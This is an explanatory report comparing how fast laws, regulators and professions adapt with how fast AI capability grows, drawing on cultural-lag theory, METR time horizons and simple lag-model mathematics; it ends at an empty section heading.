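# How quickly human institutions can adapt compared with the pace of AI capability change

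## What is being compared, and where the question comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities from month to month. The laws, professional rules and customs that govern how people build and use them also change, but on different schedules, because legislatures meet in sessions, courts wait for someone to sue, and professions train their members over years. The question is how fast these institutions can change compared with the technology and, if they are slower, how far behind they fall. People asked much the same question about railways, factory machines and cars, and a lot of the vocabulary now used for AI comes from those arguments.

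"Keeping pace" has at least three possible meanings, and in practice rules can satisfy one but not another. Rules might keep pace with capability, covering whatever AI systems can do, even if nobody uses them for it yet. They might keep pace only with use, which is easier because an ability can appear in a laboratory test well before anyone puts it to work. Or the aim might be to hold harm below a set level, in which case old rules with gaps can be good enough.

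Whether air pollution rules seem to keep pace can depend on whether we judge them by the technology's use or by the harm it causes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone started cleaning them up, and how control then caught up. Judged by use, the rules were failing until then, but they can look better judged by harm. The same article cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power generation killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and it credits tighter controls with the fall. Whether 13,200 deaths a year counts as keeping pace depends on where one sets the ceiling on harm. The article also says that late control of environmental risks can count as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime, a condition that applies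 to any fast technology.

In this report, a *capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that yet. A *norm* is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who breaks it. Doctors keep their patients' secrets partly for this reason. An *institution* is a set of shared rules together with the people or bodies that maintain them, such as a law, a regulator, a court or a profession. *Oversight* is the work institutions do to find out what people are building and doing with a technology, and to make them change course when the results are unacceptable.

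People mostly learn these rules from other people. Dual inheritance theory starts from that fact and holds that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that culture also evolves, through variation, transmission and selection. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out the theory in a 1985 book, and *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* (Richerson and Boyd, 2001) applied it to the growth of complex societies. People get all their genes from two parents at conception. They take about two decades to acquire an adult's culture, but they can learn it from anyone worth imitating and copy what others invent. Culture can therefore adapt much faster than genes. Laws and customs are part of culture, and they seem slow only in comparison with technology, which is also a product of culture.

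### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the question its first systematic treatment in 1922, as Briggle and Mitcham record in *Cultural Lag*. He distinguished material culture, such as houses, factories and machines, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and beliefs through which people adjust to material things. He argued that when material conditions change, the adaptive culture that suited the old conditions tends to persist, sometimes for many years, even though it fits the new ones badly. Cultural lag is the time between the change in conditions and the arrival of rules that suit them. Ogburn thought people could adapt before material conditions changed, but that this would take a very unusual amount of planning and foresight.

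His fullest example is the injured industrial worker. Under the old common law, a worker hurt on the job had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. That was tolerable while accidents were few and tools were simple. Nineteenth-century courts then allowed employers three defences: that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that the worker's own carelessness had contributed, or that a fellow worker was to blame. Few injured people could overcome all three. The remedy was workmen's compensation, which paid people according to their injury, without a lawsuit over fault. Ogburn judged from the growth of coal, iron, railways and industrial employment that it was needed by some point between 1850 and 1870. He dated its arrival to about 1915, when nearly all the highly industrial American states had passed a law, which makes the lag roughly half a century. He estimated that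 some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents in the forty years after 1870, assuming the accident rates of 1913 had held throughout.

The end date is fairly solid because states pass laws on known days, but the start date is a judgment about when somebody *should* have acted. No accident statistics existed to settle it. Counting from 1884, when Germany already had a compensation scheme for others to copy, shortens the lag to about thirty years. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the concept's career, describes how critics called it subjective and suggests that it survived for so long because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing impartial. Anyone who calls an AI law late has Ogburn's problem too, since they need some date on which it was due.

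### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) lays out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid harm from a technology, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. Early in its life they can change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are clear, but other technologies have come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others.

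Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the smog, the lead in petrol or the effect on social life. Decades later the problems were obvious but expensive to fix.

Faster lawmaking would shrink Ogburn's lag, but it would reduce Collingridge's dilemma little, if at all. It would help with the second half of the dilemma, where the technology becomes more entrenched with every year of delay. It would not help with the first half, because a legislature able to pass a law overnight in 1908 would still not have known what to put in it. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, misses this difference when it treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the complaint that law is slow.

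Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, much of which is practical advice. He wanted people to keep several technical options open, to prefer many small units to a few very large ones, and above all to make *corrigible* decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone at little expense.

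Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out how much it was worth spending to stay able to correct it. He answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because so much about it was already familiar.

The record since 1980 mostly supports Croy on this. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, new technologies often cause harm through mechanisms scientists already understand, such as known pollutants. Civil nuclear power is a harder case because the risks of rare, complicated accidents are difficult to calculate, but it has few operators, they are technically competent, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The article's difficult cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive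 and weakly defined, a description that fits general-purpose AI well.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers had been making their own version of the complaint for a long time. By 1858, as Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, points out, American readers could already buy two treatises on the legal problems of railways. Similar worries followed about computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, usually with some image of a race that law was losing. Bennett Moses thought the image held an insight but treated "law" and "technology" as two objects, each at a measurable stage of progress. She replaced it with four kinds of legal problem:

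- People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage something new, as when governments subsidised railway building.
- Existing rules may be unclear when applied to new conduct. Lawyers once wondered whether data in a computer counted as "writing" under the statutes on wills.
- A rule may catch conduct it should leave alone, or miss conduct it should catch, because its drafters did not have the technology in mind.
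- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

These problems can take different amounts of time to solve. One appeal-court judgment may settle what counts as writing, while a new licensing regime for a whole industry needs a statute and someone to enforce it. A single figure for "how late the law is" mixes these cases together.

The term "pacing problem" spread among legal scholars around 2011. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), which has the phrase in its subtitle, came out of a "Pacing Project" funded by the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics at Arizona State University. In the introduction, the legal scholar Andrew Askland explains why the pace of law matters. Law applies principles to facts, so judges or regulators who misunderstand the facts will apply even good principles badly. He gives the example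 of rules on information technology and privacy. Drafters describe the technology as it stands, but by the time the rule applies, people are doing something its wording doesn't cover.

Gary Marchant argues that science and technology have sped up, with computing power and biological knowledge growing exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react over recent decades. The gap he describes therefore widens, whereas Ogburn's lag could stay at thirty or fifty years forever. In the volume's foreword, the philosopher Peter French goes further, warning that the lag, if allowed to increase, will grow exponentially until law and ethics look like antiques. He offers no measurement for that, and it does not follow from Marchant's argument, because how far the law falls behind also depends on what it needs to cover and how quickly lawmakers respond.

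Others use the term more narrowly. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, Margan says that rules normally trail an innovation, and that regulators may wait on purpose until they understand it. He reserves "pacing problem" for a lag that is inordinate and unreasonable. This usage is sensible, but it raises Ogburn's difficulty again, because somebody has to decide what delay would have been reasonable. It is easier to work with the broader sense, in which the pacing problem is the claim that law and oversight change more slowly than the technology they govern. One can then ask separately how much slower they are and whether the difference does any damage.

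### Four layers with different speeds

All of this still treats institutions as if they moved together. The economist Oliver Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, sorted them into four layers and gave each a characteristic time. Applied to a hospital that buys an AI system to read its scans, his scheme looks like this:

| Layer | What belongs to it | Time for change | At the hospital |
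|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | Norms, traditions, religion | Centuries or millennia | Patients expect a doctor to answer for a diagnosis |
| Formal rules | Constitutions, laws, property rights | Decades or centuries | Medical-device and liability law |
| Governance arrangements | Contracts and the organisation of firms and agencies | A year to a decade | The contract with the supplier, the hospital's review procedure |
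| Everyday allocation | Prices, quantities, staffing | Continuous | How many scans go to the system this week |

Each layer constrains the one beneath it. The hospital can send more scans to the system tomorrow, but only within its contract, and the contract has to comply with liability law. Lower layers can also affect higher ones. If enough hospitals do the same thing, they may eventually change the law or what patients expect, though Williamson mostly left that feedback aside. So an organisation can adapt quickly and still be constrained by a higher layer that has not changed.

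A case from Marchant's chapter on American air pollution law shows how two layers can conflict. Congress wrote requirements for cleaning up ozone into a statute and tied them to the ozone standard of the day. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to upgrade that standard periodically, but Congress made no allowance for the change. When the agency upgraded the standard, the fixed requirements stopped making sense. The conflict arose because the statute's requirements couldn't change with the standard, not because the agency was too slow.

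Williamson estimated his times only to an order of magnitude, using general historical knowledge rather than a count of cases. His figure for customs is the least certain. He admitted that neither he nor fellow institutional economist Douglass North could explain why informal rules are so persistent. The customs layer also groups religion with lesser norms such as professional habits, which may not last as long.

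The figure for formal rules doesn't show how unevenly they change. Williamson allowed that wars, military occupations and financial crises occasionally make sweeping reform possible, and that governments often waste the opportunity. Otherwise, he expected major changes to take decades or more. Ogburn's compensation laws fit that expectation only if the delay before adoption is counted. No American state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 did by January 1922.

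## How fast AI capability changes

Ogburn could only estimate when industrial accidents became common enough to need a compensation law. Progress in AI is better documented, because researchers can give each new model the same tests and compare the scores. But ability has no natural unit, and the choice of unit affects how fast models seem to improve.

### Ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the best-known unit of AI capability, the *time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

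METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Then it gives an AI model tools for running code and has it attempt every task six times. Models usually fail long tasks more often than short ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results, which one can write as:

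P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs to do the task, and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because P is 0.5 when t equals h. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h divided by 4^(1/k).

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a rather flat curve, with a k of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would fail about one in ten ten-minute tasks, and its 99% horizon would be roughly half a minute. This last figure is only illustrative, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. For a hospital or a court, the success rate may matter more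 than the headline time horizon.

The hours in METR's time horizons describe how hard a task is for a person, though people often misread them as the time an AI system can work alone. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. METR's human testers come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

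### How fast the horizon doubles

METR found in 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, then among the best, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. Counting only from 2023, it was 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161), and from 2024 it was 89 days.

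These doubling times lead to very different forecasts. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year. At 131 days it grows about sevenfold, and at 89 days about seventeenfold.

Part of the difference comes from METR's choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It prefers the new set but has no fixed rule for which tasks to include.

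In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls guessing, based on the older trend, that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

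She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, an increase that would take about sixteen months at one doubling every 131 days.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The models may well have horizons longer than 16 hours.

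In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

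### What the doublings leave out

Errors in the human times affect METR's estimated time horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had finished. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

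A more serious problem is that some doublings of the time horizon may be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. Models moved through the easier range between those dates, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from how difficulty varies across the tasks rather than from faster progress.

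The tasks are also narrow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends in these fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The doubling time for software may therefore apply to other fields, even though the horizon in hours does not.

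### The Epoch index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average would mislead, since some tests are harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. Epoch AI therefore uses a method from educational testing, where statisticians estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions together.

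Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of this kind. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Epoch then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

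Those two anchors are conventions, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. So a model with 150 points isn't 15% more capable than one with 130, and the index has no meaningful doubling time. It can still show whether progress has sped up or slowed down, if a point represents roughly the same gain in capability at both ends of the scale.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that frontier scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, which do not work through a problem at length before answering. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

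In April 2026, Epoch tested whether progress had really accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking which best predicted later models' results. Progress sped up on Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

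All three measures that sped up rely mainly on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, so developers can use reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding. The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they test similar skills and developers were working hard to improve those skills.

Progress at a single company may also develop differently from progress at the frontier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI research there. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own index had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*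 (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate was that speed had roughly doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On this account, the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, and Anthropic had its own in late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, perhaps because it learned to train reasoning models at scale. If so, institutions face a faster but fairly steady rate of change, whereas the rate could keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development.

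### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining loss, a measure that developers had mostly kept private. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its *loss* is the average of −log p over text it has not seen, where p is the probability it assigned to each piece that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by this loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

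*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that ability grew seven times faster. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), yet their score on the Epoch index rose from 126 to 153. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a closer comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and does not count towards the loss.

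The cause of the 2026 break is also in dispute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In that case, the steep part of the line reflects two years of ordinary research arriving together, and it won't last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. The Epoch index and METR's own capability index don't show a matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

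### Sudden jumps and ordinary work

Scores on a single test can change much more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, in runs that ARC Prize verified. Changing the set-up therefore raised the score by about 30 points. Scores are also limited to between 0% and 100%, so models can improve steadily for years while scoring nothing and then pass most of the test within months. A regulator who waited for the score to start rising would have had less than eight months to act.

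Measured AI capability is lower on ordinary work than on benchmarks. METR's *Notes* lists a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from the Epoch index with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with an OpenAI estimate that works out to about 12 minutes.

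Naam's ratios are rough because his inferred hours lie far beyond what METR could measure reliably at the time. His comparison of growth is more relevant here, and it shows that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the benchmarks had predicted. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but they are a reason not to apply a benchmark's doubling time directly to everyday work.

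Only the time horizons give a doubling time that can be used to calculate lag. The 131-day figure is a reasonable central estimate for recent software ability, and the other two figures give a slower and a faster case.

| Measure | Doubling time or change | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon, 2019–2025 | 196 days | A long-run trend in software tasks |
| METR horizon since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | A central estimate for recent software ability, sensitive to the choice of tasks |
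| METR horizon since 2024 | 89 days | A fast case, from a short period |
| Epoch index | None; 14 points a year since September 2024 | A claim that progress sped up in programming and mathematics |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | None; yearly fall 7.1 times steeper since February 2026 | A claim about one stage of training at one company |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | None; under 1% to 70.3% in eight months | A warning that a test can go from unsolved to mostly solved within a year |

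## How to calculate how far behind an institution falls

A doubling time measures only how fast the technology improves. Calculating an institution's lag also requires knowing how quickly the institution corrects rules that no longer fit.

Suppose a regulator writes supervision rules for AI agents that can complete one-hour tasks, and the agents then improve. Let x be the position of the actual rule, and θ (theta) the position of the rule that would suit today's agents. The lag is the distance between them, L = θ − x. The simplest model assumes that the institution keeps closing the remaining gap at a constant rate r, its response rate:

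dx/dt = r(θ − x)

The left side is the speed at which the rule changes, which doubles if the gap doubles. Engineers call this a goal-seeking loop, and teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give radioactive decay as an example. If θ stays constant, the gap halves every ln 2/r years, or about 0.69/r. A response rate of 0.35 a year therefore halves the gap about every two years.

### A target that moves at a steady speed

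Now let θ move away at a steady speed v. At first the gap is small, so the institution corrects slowly and the gap widens. A wider gap produces faster correction, until the rule is moving as fast as the target. In symbols, the lag changes at the rate dL/dt = v − rL. It stops changing when rL = v, which gives:

L = v/r

If an institution starts with no lag, its lag reaches half of this value after one halving time and three-quarters after two. An institution can therefore look more up to date while a technology is new than it will be later.

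Once the lag becomes constant, the rule changes as fast as the technology but never catches up. An institution that steadily issues new rules may therefore still be far behind.

Dividing the lag by v converts it to years and gives 1/r. With r = 0.35, the rules always suit the technology of about 2.9 years ago, however fast it advances. The lag in years depends only on the institution, but the lag in capability also depends on how fast the technology advances.

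### The lag in doublings

Time horizons grow by doubling, so θ and x are easier to work with on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step. If capability doubles every four months, slightly faster than METR's central estimate of 131 days, and the needed rule changes at the same rate, v is 3 doublings a year.

An institution that halves its gap every two years settles about 8.7 doublings behind (3/0.35), a factor of about 400. Rules made for one-hour tasks would apply to agents that can complete 400-hour tasks, or ten weeks of full-time work. If the institution halves its gap every year instead, it settles about 4.3 doublings behind, a factor of about 20. Doubling the response rate halves the number of doublings, which reduces the factor to its square root. These response rates are illustrations, not measurements of real institutions.

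In the 2011 volume on the pacing problem, Peter French warned that the lag would grow exponentially. In the model, it does grow exponentially when measured in hours. If the rule is at one hour and capability is at 400, four months later they are at two and 800, and the difference has doubled. But the lag is still 8.7 doublings, or 2.9 years.

The factor of 400 depends heavily on measuring the gap on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the institution closes half the gap in *hours* every two years, instead of half the gap in doublings. Capability that doubles every four months grows at a continuous rate g of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08 a year. The rule then settles at a constant fraction of capability, r/(r + g), which is one-seventh, so the same response rate r gives a factor of 7 instead of 400.

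The results differ so much because covering half the distance from 1 hour to 400 hours takes the rule to about 200 hours, while covering half the doublings takes it only to 20. Lawmakers can skip many doublings at once by replacing an old rule with one written for the latest systems. A profession that builds each year's training on the last may find every doubling about equally hard, as the logarithmic scale assumes.

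There is no agreed scale for measuring how far an institution falls behind AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a similar gap as AI capability minus society's capacity to control it. They treat this gap only as conceptual shorthand because the two quantities have no common unit. They add that converting both to scores between 0 and 1 would not make them comparable.

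### A target that speeds up

Capability may also accelerate, as it seems to have done on several of METR's and Epoch AI's measures. Let the target's speed be v + at, where t is time in years and a is the amount by which the speed, in doublings per year, increases each year. The lag then changes at the rate v + at − rL.

Try a lag that grows in a straight line, L = p + qt. Its rate of change is q, so q must equal v + at − rp − rqt at every moment. The terms containing t cancel only if q = a/r. The remaining terms then give p = v/r − a/r². Apart from a start-up effect that fades away, the lag is therefore:

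L = v/r + at/r − a/r²

The middle term grows without limit, and the last is a constant correction. Together, the terms make the lag equal to the speed the target had 1/r years ago, divided by r.

For example, the institution that has settled 8.7 doublings behind will fall further behind if the target's speed, initially 3 doublings a year, rises by 0.5 every year. After five years the lag is about 12.4 doublings, a factor of roughly 5,600, although the lag in time never exceeds 2.9 years. The institution is no slower than before, but the lag in doublings grows because more change happens during each year of delay.

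Biologists have found the same division in models of evolving populations. *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) considers a population whose best-suited trait keeps shifting. If the shift slows down, the harm from lagging behind eventually disappears. If the shift continues at a constant speed, the harm is finite, and if it keeps accelerating, adaptation fails.

### A fixed delay

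Lawmakers often rewrite a rule all at once, so a simple model is a fixed delay of D months between the state of the technology the rule was written for and the day the rule takes effect. If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/d) during the delay. A 36-month delay gives a factor of about 35 if capability doubles every seven months and 512 if it doubles every four. The time lawmaking takes varies widely, so 36 months is only an illustration. After the rule takes effect, the factor doubles with each further doubling of capability until the rule is revised.

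*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, divides the delay into three parts: the time before the effects of deployment become visible, the time institutions take to respond, and the time before support reaches the people affected. The delay ends with an enforceable obligation or a formal regulatory review, not with a public statement or preliminary consultation.

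When delays follow one another, their lengths add and their factors multiply. With a four-month doubling time, taking 12 months to notice a change contributes a factor of 8 and taking 24 months to respond contributes 64, for a total factor of 512. Saving a year at either stage divides the total by 8. Liu cautions that the stages don't always come in sequence, and that a regulator may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while missing most of them.

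The table shows the results of both models for METR's three doubling times, on the logarithmic scale and assuming that the needed rule changes as fast as capability.

| Doubling time | Gap halved every two years | Gap halved every year | Fixed 36-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 5.4 doublings (factor 42) | 2.7 (6) | 5.6 (48) |
| 131 days | 8.0 (260) | 4.0 (16) | 8.4 (330) |
| 89 days | 11.8 (3,700) | 5.9 (61) | 12.3 (5,100) |

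Small errors in the doubling time become large errors in the factor. For an institution that halves its gap every two years, METR's confidence interval around the 131-day doubling time gives a factor anywhere from about 90 to 920.

Some rules also take effect gradually, so starting a year earlier can reduce the gap by a different amount than finishing the rollout a year faster. In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, Kim (2026) draws S-shaped curves for the spread of generative AI and for institutional coverage, then adds up the gap between them over time. The institutional curve uses dates from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force 1.67 years after the launch of ChatGPT and then began a two-year rollout. Starting a year earlier reduces the total gap by 64.2%, while shortening the rollout by a year reduces it by 30.3%.

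This result follows almost entirely from how far each change shifts the institution's curve. Starting a year earlier moves the whole curve by a year, but shortening the rollout by a year moves its midpoint by only six months. The midpoints of the two curves are 1.67 years apart, so the earlier start alone would remove about 60% of the gap, and the shorter rollout alone about 30%. Kim presents the percentages as illustrations of a tendency. The model also assumes that the technology levels off, which guarantees that the institution eventually catches up.

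### The maximum sustainable rate of change

In the lag model, an institution can follow a target moving at any steady speed, but it stays some distance behind. Biologists added a limit to that distance. Lynch and Lande (1993) and Bürger and Lynch (1995) studied populations in which the best value of a trait, such as body size, moves steadily as the environment changes.

Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, model a population whose average trait moves a fraction s of the way towards the optimum each generation. This is the lag model with generations in place of years. The lag settles at κ/s, where κ is how far the optimum moves each generation.

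The further the average is from the optimum, the fewer offspring survive. If each individual has b offspring, the population can replace itself only while at least 1 in b survives, which sets a largest tolerable lag. Multiplying that lag by s gives the fastest change the population can follow, approximately:

κc = V_G √(2 ln b / V_S)

V_G is the genetic variation in the trait, and a larger V_S means that survival falls more gradually with distance from the optimum. If b = 2, V_S = 10 and V_G = 0.5, the tolerable lag is about 3.7 units of the trait, the population closes about 5% of the gap per generation, and the limit is about 0.19 units per generation.

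Above the limit, a population shrinks and loses genetic variation, so it responds more slowly, falls further behind and shrinks even more. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) point out in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that a population can recover from a single sudden change after shrinking for a while, but has no chance to catch up with an optimum that moves steadily.

Estimates of the fastest change a population can sustain have fallen. Bürger and Lynch suggested a limit of about 10% of a standard deviation of the trait per generation, though possibly as little as 1%. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from field studies. Only 5.1% survived all 240,000 generations of directional change, and the limit for typical species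 was 2–4% or less. The researchers also warn that a population changing at a steady pace may seem to be keeping up with its environment while falling further behind.

The same general formula applies to institutions, although these percentages do not, because institutions have no generations or genes in this sense. The fastest sustainable change equals the response rate times the largest tolerable lag. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* uses the same idea to compare the actual lag of wild populations with the critical lag at which they only just replace themselves.

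Suppose a society could tolerate rules that were four doublings out of date, a factor of 16. An institution that halves its gap every two years could then keep up with about 1.4 doublings a year, or one every 8.7 months. If it halved the gap every year, it could keep up with a doubling every 4.3 months. The tolerable lag is the hardest number to justify, because it depends on how much harm people will accept. An institution that exceeds it would collapse as a population does only if being behind also made the institution slower, for instance because skilled staff left.

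The limit can also depend on how many variants exist. *Failure of the fittest* (Hall, Forien and colleagues, 2026) found that finite populations of asexual organisms collapse at slower rates of environmental change than the standard equations predict. Those equations assume an infinite population, in which some organism always has the ideal trait. In a finite population, fast change can leave none with it, and the population size needed to prevent this rises exponentially with the square of the speed of change. Governments that copy one another's laws likewise gain little if none of them has a law that fits. But the comparison is loose, because lawmakers can combine parts of several laws. In this they are more like sexually reproducing populations, for which the standard equations matched the simulations.

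### Why delayed correction can overshoot

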